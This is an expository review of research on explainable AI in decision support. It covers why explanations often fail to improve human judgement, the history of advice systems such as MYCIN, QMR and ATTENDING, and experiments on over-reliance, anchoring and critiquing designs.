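# Why explanations of AI advice often fail to improve human decisions, and designs that support human judgement instead

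## Decision support that recommends and explains, and how its effect is measured

A decision support tool is a computer system that helps a person make a decision but leaves the final choice to them. Doctors use such tools for diagnosis, banks for loan applications and judges for bail decisions. Many current tools contain a machine-learning model, which bases its answers on patterns in large numbers of past cases and is usually too complex for its users to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the family of methods that show people how or why an AI system reached an output. One hope is that people will decide better if they see reasons alongside the AI's answer, and many experiments have tested this since about 2020.

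The standard arrangement in the field is recommendation-driven support, in which the tool gives one answer, usually with reasons, and the person accepts or rejects it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the widely used explanation method LIME, gives a medical example. A tool suggests to a doctor that a patient has flu, and shows that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can then accept the diagnosis or overrule it.

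### Kinds of explanation

The list of symptoms is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input pushed the model towards or away from its output. To find the scores, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with a random selection of features removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies that most resemble the real record. The doctor's screen shows a handful of the weights. They describe how the model behaves for records similar to this patient's, so a headache may carry a different weight for the next patient.

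For images, the explanation is usually a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the output. On a chest X-ray, it might highlight a patch of one lung. LIME can produce something similar by greying out patches of the image and recording how the output changes.

A tool can also show earlier patients whose records resemble the current patient's, along with the diagnoses they turned out to have. The doctor then has to judge whether the similarities are relevant to the diagnosis.

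A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for instance that without the headache the model would have suggested a cold. Miller (2023) points out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that a doctor who gets this explanation learns why the model did not suggest a cold, but gets no reasons to think that a cold may be the right diagnosis.

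Written reasons have become common with large language models, which tend to follow an answer with a paragraph supporting it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such a paragraph argues that the answer is correct and need not describe how the model arrived at it. They easily obtained such paragraphs for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

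### What reasons should do, and the charge that they often fail

Explanations can help because a doctor knows things the model doesn't. The doctor can judge whether the symptoms listed in an explanation make medical sense, and accept or reject the diagnosis accordingly. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94% of unseen test posts right, but the words it relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", and a person needs no training in machine learning to see that these have nothing to do with either subject.

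The doctor's problem is harder, though. The classifier was a bad model with visibly bad reasons. A diagnostic tool in use will more often be a decent model that is wrong about some patients, and its reasons can look just as sensible for those patients as for the others. For example, sneezing and headache are fair grounds for suspecting flu even when the patient has a cold.

Miller argues that many people do not engage with explanations closely enough for their decisions to improve, and concludes that tools should instead supply evidence for and against the options a person is considering. Experiments have had mixed results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and they list feature-based and example-based explanations among the measures that made no difference.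 By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that, in a manufacturing task, domain experts who saw heat maps explaining the AI's output had a median error rate one fifth that of experts who saw the output without an explanation.

### Terms for good and bad reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means departing from it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these errors misuse and disuse in an older taxonomy that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recounts. Reliance is behaviour, so researchers distinguish it from trust, an attitude they measure with questionnaires. For example, a doctor short of time may follow a tool without trusting it much.

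Automation bias, the tendency to take an answer as correct because a machine produced it, may lead a doctor to over-rely on AI advice. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept from a machine an answer that one would have accepted from a person, may lead to under-reliance.

Anchoring is a more general habit of staying too close to the first answer one sees. It can make people rely too much or too little on AI advice. A doctor who reads the AI's suggestion of "flu" before examining the patient may never seriously consider another diagnosis. If the doctor has already written down "cold", they may dismiss a correct suggestion of flu.

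If a doctor and a tool make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's, so the pair could in principle do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. It is a much higher standard than helping the person, and the average study does not meet it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 papers on people working with generative AI and pool their results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also measured the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

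### How experiments measure the effect

To measure what explanations add, an experiment needs at least three groups: people who decide alone, people who see the AI's answer, and people who see the answer with reasons. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice generally made people more accurate, but it found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. The researchers note that without the group that saw only the answer, they could reasonably have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the advice.

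Experimenters also have to choose when the advice appears. In a concurrent design, the doctor sees the case and the suggested diagnosis together. In a sequential design, the doctor records a first judgement, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the sequential design, because the first judgement shows what the advice changed. If the doctor and the AI both chose flu at first, a final answer of flu is no evidence of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the doctor's first judgement and the advice differ. In those cases, switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right is also a mistake.

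The sequential design encourages people to anchor on their own first answer. It also differs from much real work, where the advice is on the screen from the start. For these reasons, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the concurrent design.

People can follow AI advice in part. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose combinations of fluid volume and blood-pressure drugs from a grid. Some picked a treatment one step away from a plan the AI had mentioned, which helped preserve the quality of decisions when the advice was poor. Counting only accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this partial influence.

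Other experiments ask for a probability and commonly use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the doctor puts the chance of flu at 80%, the score for that case is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the patient has flu, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Unlike a count of correct answers, the Brier score penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

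### Why higher accuracy need not mean better judgement

Most experiments measure accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Accuracy can mislead, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose the doctor has to choose between two diagnoses, flu and a cold, and the AI is right about 80% of patients. Let *a* be the share of cases in which doctors follow the AI when it is right, and *b* the share in which they follow it when it is wrong. With only two options, rejecting a wrong suggestion means landing on the right diagnosis. The doctors' final accuracy is then

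team accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *b*)

The first term is right advice that the doctors accepted, and the second is wrong advice that they turned down. Three pairs of values give quite different pictures:

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Advice followed overall | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 0.85 | 0.60 | 80% | 76% |
| Explanations that make people follow more | 0.95 | 0.85 | 93% | 79% |
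| Explanations that help people tell right from wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 88% | 84% |

In the second row, the doctors are worse at telling right advice from wrong, even though their accuracy has risen by three points and researchers could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions. Before, the doctors followed right advice 25 percentage points more often than wrong advice; now the gap is 10 points. Their accuracy rose because they followed the AI more often, which helps on average when the AI is right four times in five. The team exceeds the 80% that the AI would have scored alone only in the third row.

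Schoeffer and colleagues consider the extreme case in which people cannot distinguish right from wrong advice at all. Then *a* and *b* are equal, and with this AI the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.6*a*. Accuracy rises steadily from 20% for doctors who reject everything to 80% for doctors who accept everything, even though none of them can tell good advice from bad. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy merely by being persuasive, provided that the AI is right more often than not, but persuasion alone cannot make the team more accurate than the AI. To beat the AI, doctors must reject more wrong suggestions than right ones. Because right suggestions are four times as common here, doctors must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. In the third row they are eight times as likely (40% against 5%).

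The same line gives a baseline for the other rows. Doctors who followed a random 80% of the advice would score 68%, so judgement added eight points to reach the 76% in the first row. Doctors who followed a random 93% would score just under 76%, so judgement added about three points in the second row. The size of this decline depends on the measure. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to look at where a team's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible at its own rate of following advice. On that measure the first two rows are nearly level, at 0.40 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, because doctors who follow almost all the advice have little room to choose well or badly. Neither measure supports the conclusion that judgement clearly improved, which a reader would draw from accuracy alone.

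The second row shows signs of both under-reliance and over-reliance. The team scores 79% and the AI 80%, so the doctors would have done better to accept every suggestion, which looks like under-reliance. But 17 of their 21 percentage points of error come from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by definition. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction across the literature and traced it to a definition that combines two failings. People may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they may follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong cases. The framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and measures how much performance is lost to each failing. Telling doctors how accurate the tool is might correct the overall rate, but following it on the right cases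 requires something that distinguishes one patient from another.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the gain from working with an AI, compared with working alone, was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. They call this result exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Even if the explanations did cause the larger gains, those gains could have come from people deferring more to an AI that was better at the task than they were.

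An experimenter has to report *a* and *b* separately to distinguish these possibilities, as Kim and colleagues did. Their 308 participants saw a language model's answers to hard, two-option factual questions before giving their own. Adding written reasons raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Even without reasons, people followed wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding links to sources instead of reasons raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, although participants opened a link only about 28% of the time. With both links and reasons, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9%.

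## Early advice programs in medicine and aviation, and what their designers assumed

Tools that give an answer and then explain it date from the 1970s. Many early ones were expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge of a narrow subject, often as rules, and applied it to individual cases. MYCIN, which a Stanford University group began in 1972, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Newell, in his *Foreword* to a book about the project, called it "the granddaddy of expert systems", although the laboratory that built it gave precedence to DENDRAL, a chemistry program begun in the mid-1960s.

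*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how MYCIN's developers first planned a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn about unsuitable antibiotics. It would have needed data from three separate hospital computers and enough medical knowledge to judge a prescription. But a program with that much knowledge could also recommend treatments, and if doctors typed in the patient's details, nobody would have to link the computers. Partly for convenience, the team instead modelled MYCIN on the infectious-disease specialist whom a doctor calls in for advice.

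### A consultation with MYCIN

Doctors consulted the program at a computer terminal, typing answers to its questions about the patient and the laboratory results. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule was roughly this: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

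The program worked backwards from the conclusion it needed. To identify an organism, it collected all the rules with conclusions about the organism's identity and checked their conditions one at a time. If other rules could settle a condition, it checked those rules in the same way; otherwise it asked the doctor. Its questions therefore followed one line of reasoning and then the next. Once it had a list of likely organisms, it selected drugs that would act against them and suit the patient.

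The 0.7 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that states how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Medical experts estimated these numbers from experience. Suppose the doctor is sure of the first two conditions and gives the third a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN took the least certain condition and multiplied it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supports the same organism with 0.4, the two combine as

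combined certainty = *x* + *y*(1 − *x*) = 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 ≈ 0.74

Each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1, or certainty, so several weak signs can add up to a strong conclusion without exceeding it. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) describes this pairing of rules with numbers as a forerunner of more rigorous methods for handling uncertainty, such as causal probabilistic networks.

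The doctor could interrupt at any point. If the doctor answered a question by typing WHY, the program showed the rule it was working on, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion it was working toward. A second WHY showed the rule that needed that conclusion, and so on up the chain. To trace the reasoning in the other direction, the doctor could type HOW and name a conclusion, and the program showed the rules that had produced it.

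MYCIN's explanations had an advantage over most of those that today's tools give, because they displayed the rules that had led to its advice. LIME, for example, has to estimate from outside a model which inputs mattered to it. But Randolph Miller recounts in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that William Clancey, who adapted MYCIN for teaching, found that its rules mixed medical facts with instructions about what to do next. The medical grounds for a rule were often missing. One of Clancey's examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so WHY could not display it. A doctor would have had to know the reason already to judge whether an exception was justified.

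The MYCIN team's first grant application, in October 1973, listed explanations as one of three goals, along with the consultations themselves and a way for experts to teach the program new rules. Shortliffe's book on MYCIN, *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*, discusses the program's ability to explain its decisions under the heading of acceptability. The designers thus supposed that doctors would accept advice more readily if they could inspect the reasoning. Whether the reasoning would help doctors notice bad advice is a separate question.

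Victor Yu and colleagues published the best-known evaluation of MYCIN in 1979. They collected treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several less experienced people. Eight outside experts then judged the plans without knowing who or what had produced them. They found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists. MYCIN's advice was therefore about as good as a specialist's on this small set of cases. But nobody in the study treated a patient or changed a plan after reading that advice, so the study did not show how doctors would have decided with MYCIN's help.

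MYCIN never entered routine use. It dealt with only some kinds of infection and ran on a research machine, and doctors had to type in information that often existed on another computer. The developers chose their programming language because it made the program easy to change, and cared much less about speed. These obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the advice or explanations, so MYCIN's failure to spread is poor evidence about either.

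### What physicians asked for

In 1980 two members of the Stanford group, Teach and Shortliffe, asked 146 doctors to rate 15 possible capabilities of such programs from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). In the results, published as *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Being available at any time and place came second, at 1.14. The doctors rated freedom from error much lower, giving −0.25 to never making a mistake in treatment and −0.45 to never making a wrong diagnosis. They gave their lowest rating, −0.80, to a program whose advice would become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

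Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even a very accurate one. They recommended that programs justify their advice in terms doctors would understand and find persuasive.

The ratings are good evidence that these doctors liked the idea of explanations, but weaker evidence about doctors in general. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing taught by people who were building consultation programs. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, the 41% who returned a questionnaire sent to 149 people. The data don't fully support the prediction that doctors would reject unexplained advice, because most respondents were giving opinions about programs they had never used, and nearly half had no experience with computers.

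The answers also raise a problem that the survey did not explore. Doctors who accept that a program will sometimes be wrong have to catch its mistakes themselves, and a persuasive justification may make that harder. Kim and colleagues found the same problem more than forty years later with the written reasons that language models give.

### The "Greek Oracle" and programs that criticise

INTERNIST-1, a diagnosis program begun at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, took the model of the computer as consultant further than MYCIN did. It covered all of general internal medicine. The doctor translated the patient's case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, typed them in and watched the program work towards one or more diagnoses. The process usually took 60 to 90 minutes, according to Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973.

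In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor gives a diagnostic program the whole case and waits for a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed this model in part for the poor uptake of such programs. Randolph Miller later said that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. Most need help with some part of it, and they know things about the patient that never reach the program. He and Masarie were criticising their own earlier work, which gives their view some weight, but they based it on experience and presented it as their belief.

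Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), used the same medical knowledge differently. For each disease, the Pittsburgh team had rated every associated finding on two scales: how strongly it suggests the disease (0 to 5) and how often patients with the disease have it (1 to 5). Fever, for example, scored 0 and 4 for alcoholic hepatitis, because it is far too common in other illnesses to point to hepatitis, but most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have it.

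INTERNIST-1 had used these numbers to reach its own diagnosis. QMR was a set of tools that the doctor chose from to suit the case, and most of them gave a result in seconds or a few minutes. One tool let the doctor enter a suspected diagnosis and produced three ranked lists: the patient's findings that the diagnosis would explain, expected findings that the patient did not have, and unchecked findings that would help confirm it. A doctor who suspected alcoholic hepatitis in a patient without a fever could expect to see the missing fever in the second list. The tool therefore examined the doctor's own diagnosis and included evidence against it. Evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, resembles this function.

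By then, Perry Miller at Yale University had built a whole program around the same idea. In ATTENDING, which dates from the early 1980s, an anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and a proposed anaesthetic plan. The program then printed a few paragraphs on the plan's risks and benefits and on alternatives that might be safer. This approach, which researchers call critiquing, requires the doctor to think the case through before getting any advice from the computer. A critiquing program can also be useful when its knowledge is incomplete, because it can comment on the parts of a plan it covers and leave the rest to the doctor.

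Doctors may anchor on their own plan and dismiss the computer's criticism. Experiments are needed to tell whether this is a greater danger than anchoring on the computer's plan, but the designers of QMR and ATTENDING argued mostly from their knowledge of clinical work.

Giving doctors more control did not guarantee success either. The Pittsburgh team handed out free copies of QMR at meetings of the American College of Physicians and found that even very capable doctors could not use it productively after an hour's lecture. They had to work on problems of their own, with an experienced user beside them. A company sold QMR during the 1990s, but sales eventually faltered. Randolph Miller suspects that buyers got too little training. In 1994 he wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was yet in widespread use, although simpler diagnostic programs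 had become very common.

### Pilots who saw the computer's route first

One of the first experiments to give experts different amounts of computer advice on the same task was in aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute a flight because of bad weather. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program.

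In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes. The second version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third had all of this and also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. All three gave access to the same weather data. Every pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud.

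In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route, and all 30 pilots sensibly detoured north. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their routes did so, and six chose a path further away. Sketching one leg at a time had made them zoom in on the point where the route turned back towards the storm, and there they considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map and decided that it was fine. Both choices were reasonable, so this case shows no harm from the difference in how the pilots thought.

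In the second case, pilots with more help from the computer chose the better route more often. Storms blocked the way again, and the southern detour looked easier but had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never displayed the winds. Nine of the ten pilots with the search function, and all ten with automatic suggestions, took the northern route.

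Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would suggest a bad route. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, and the first route it suggested ran east between two severe storms that could merge. Going west was much safer. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, in each group.

| Version | Took the computer's route in the first case | Took the bad eastern route in the third case | Worked out more than one kind of detour in the third case |
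|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Computer searches on request | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Computer suggests automatically | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The researchers emphasise that the suggestion led 40% of the pilots in the third group to a bad plan. But this rests on a comparison of four pilots with one, and they report no significance test for it. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a probability of about 0.30 for a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. The third case alone therefore does not establish that automatic suggestions cause bad choices. The evidence that they change how pilots search is stronger, because the differences in the first case and in the last column of the table are too large to attribute easily to chance.

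The last column is the most instructive result because it rules out the simplest explanation of over-reliance, that pilots accepted the advice blindly. Nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion worked out at least one other kind of detour in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew up the western route and rejected it because it had moderate turbulence towards the end. They then fell back on the computer's suggestion, the eastern route, which they treated as the default and hardly tested. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

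Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow label, because it describes the outcome without helping a designer decide what to change. They also argue that people don't necessarily decide well just because they do the work themselves. The sketching pilot who took the bad eastern route arrived at it unaided, choosing one point on the map at a time without comparing whole routes. Another sketched a detour around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

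They proposed that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. They expected this to make pilots look at the weather data again, but they did not test it. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. Researchers have since returned to the problem with tools that support pilots throughout a flight.

The experiment shows what can happen when a suggestion comes first, but not how much a good explanation would have helped. The computer listed which limits on turbulence and rain its route satisfied, but gave no further reasons, and the pilots got no warning that the route assumed the forecast was correct. A one-sentence warning might have prevented some of their mistakes.

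### A test of critiquing

Smith, one of the three researchers on the flight-planning study, also helped test the alternative. Before a blood transfusion, laboratory staff must identify the antibodies in the patient's blood, because some would attack the donated blood cells. They mix the patient's blood with several kinds of test cells and work out which antibodies could explain the pattern of reactions. They can easily rule out the right antibody by mistake or overlook a second one. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) built an expert system that criticised the technologist's analysis instead of doing the analysis for them.

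Guerlain and colleagues gave two groups of medical technologists four cases of the kind they handle at work. One group used the critiquing system, and the other had no decision support. The group with the system misidentified antibodies significantly less often (p < 0.000005). Guerlain and colleagues note that few earlier studies had tested critiquing at all.

The result is evidence that critiquing works better than no help, but not that it works better than recommendations, because no group received the system's own answer to accept or reject. Comparing it with the flight-planning study does not settle the question either, since the tasks and the quality of the advice differ. The pilots' third case was included because the computer handled it badly. A fair comparison would give two groups of similar people the same cases, and present the same underlying knowledge to one group as a recommendation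 and to the other as criticism.

### What DARPA's programme kept

By the 2010s the leading AI systems learned from data and had no rules that a user could call up with the WHY command. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year programme to make such systems explainable, which did much to establish the name XAI. David Gunning and David Aha, who described the programme in 2019, expected the systems to support people by recommending a decision and justifying it with an explanation.

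Later systems kept MYCIN's arrangement, in which the machine answered first and the explanation concerned that answer. The view of what was wrong had also changed little. Tim Miller cites Gunning and Aha among those who observed that organisations deploy AI systems and people then largely ignore them, and he describes explanations as intended to correct this unwarranted distrust. Teach and Shortliffe had drawn a similar lesson from their questionnaires in 1981.

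Unlike its predecessors, the programme required its teams to test their explanations on users. Gunning and Aha expected a good explanation to give the user a better understanding of the system, which would then lead to suitable trust and better performance. They proposed to measure these steps separately, so that an explanation that users liked would not automatically count as one that improved their decisions. But the teams were testing explanations for a recommendation, and the model did not include the order ATTENDING had used, in which the user gave a plan first and the computer then commented on it.

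## Predicting apartment prices with a transparent model

DARPA's programme assumed that people who understand a system better will also use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a model simple enough for anyone to work through by hand. Its four experiments, with 3,800 people, measured how well participants understood the model separately from how well they used it. Those who understood it best did not use it any better, and on unusual cases, seeing how the model worked sometimes made participants' estimates worse.

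### One set of predictions, shown in four ways

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City. For each apartment they saw eight facts, such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. (This is a different task from the house-price one that researchers later used to test evaluative AI.) Most participants also saw a prediction from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The simpler of two versions used only the bathrooms and the floor area:

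predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million.

The researchers varied two features commonly thought to affect how easy a model is to understand. Two groups of participants had the two-input model, and two had a version that used all eight facts. In each pair, one group saw the model's weights and the other saw only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour on those apartments could come only from how the model was presented.

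The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on public record before collecting data. They expected people to be best at guessing the output of the visible two-input model, and to follow it more closely than the hidden eight-input model on ordinary apartments. For unusual apartments, they predicted only that the groups would differ, because someone who understands a model may be better able to correct it but may also follow it more readily. They privately expected a visible model to help.

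The first experiment paid 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a flat $2.50 each. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices, then estimated the prices of twelve more without feedback. For each of the twelve, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had odd layouts.

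### Predicting the model, following it and catching its mistakes

The table shows average gaps for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment.

| Presentation | Guess of the model's prediction vs the prediction | Own estimate vs the model's prediction | Own estimate vs the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Visible, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
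| Hidden, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-input formula were by far the best at predicting the model's output, as expected, but those who saw all eight weights were the worst.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to follow it more. The gap between people's estimates and the model's was about the same for the visible two-input model as for the hidden eight-input one. Based on the published predictions and prices, someone who copied every displayed prediction would have been off by about $165,000 on average, while people who adjusted the predictions were off by $232,000 or more. They relied on the model too little however it was presented, but still did far better than people who had no model.

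For the odd apartments, people needed to depart from the model rather than follow it. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values the three bathrooms at $1,050,000 and the whole apartment at about $1.5 million, because it can't account for a third bathroom being of little use in a one-bedroom apartment. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no real price, but they were confident that the model's figure was too high. Average estimates in the four groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People with a visible model stayed closer to its figure than people with a hidden one (p = 0.003).

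The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People with a model did worse on this apartment than people without one, and those with a visible model did worse than those with a hidden one. But the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's. That measure treats an estimate $100,000 above the model's figure the same as one $100,000 below it, so it is a poor test of whether people corrected the mistake.

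The results show why predicting a model's output, which researchers call simulating it, is different from catching its errors. A person can simulate the two-input model with only the formula and some arithmetic, but to catch its mistake about the third bathroom, they need to know something about apartments that the formula leaves out. Someone can therefore simulate the model perfectly and still accept a price of $1.5 million. Researchers still use simulation to test understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, participants learn to predict an AI's classifications from heat maps. A good score on such a test would not show that people can tell when the AI is wrong.

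A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American prices. This time the researchers preregistered the prediction that people would find it harder to correct a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked, and the results for the three-bathroom apartment supported it (p < 0.001).

### Overload, anchoring and a warning

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then saw each apartment again with the model's prediction and could revise their estimate. The researchers calculated the weight that each person gave to the advice:

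weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who changes their estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so they gave it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for the visible two-input model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-input one, which is not a significant difference. Across all four groups, people gave visible models more weight than hidden ones (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, though, people's estimates for ordinary apartments were slightly further from the predictions of visible models, so the effect of visibility on how closely people follow a model does not seem to be stable.

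On the odd apartments, people with visible models now corrected the predictions as well as anyone else. One explanation Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested is that a screen full of weights and sums may overload people and draw their attention away from the apartment's layout. People who had already estimated every price by themselves, though, had probably looked at the layouts more carefully.

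The other reason was anchoring. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of what the model would predict stayed on the screen while they made their final estimates. People who could see the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price. People who couldn't see it seem to have assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. That mistake may have given them a better anchor for their own estimates.

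A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and therefore this source of anchoring. It used only the two-input model, either visible or hidden. For two odd apartments, half the participants also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. The table gives the average estimates in millions of dollars.

| Apartment | Model's prediction | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
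|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again stayed closer to its inflated figures than people who didn't, so the harm did not depend on the guessing step. With the warning, the gap between the two groups disappeared for the larger apartment and roughly halved for the smaller one, though a rough calculation from the published results suggests the halving could be due to chance.

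The warning's success fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. People with the visible model may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the price anyway because the formula looked reasonable. A message to consider the layout would have helped in that case too. The researchers did not track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud, so they could not tell whether people overlooked the layout or deferred to the model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because its participants were more likely to misinterpret explanations of models that seemed easy to understand.

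The two possibilities call for different designs. If people overlook the layout, a tool could hide the model's weights until someone asks to see them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose. If people defer to a formula because it looks plausible, hiding the weights would help only those who never ask. The researchers also propose asking people for their own predictions first and training a second model to flag unusual cases. In the experiment, they knew in advance which apartments needed a warning. A working tool would have to detect such cases and would miss some.

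### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the values. The other five used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to explain a more complex model.

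The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as might happen if someone filled in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a suspicious spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants noticed 2.5 of six issues on average, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

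Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw scrambled explanations, which swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. Compared with people who saw the real explanations, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did not ignore the content altogether. But they rated the model about as ready for use and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately say what the score on its axis meant.

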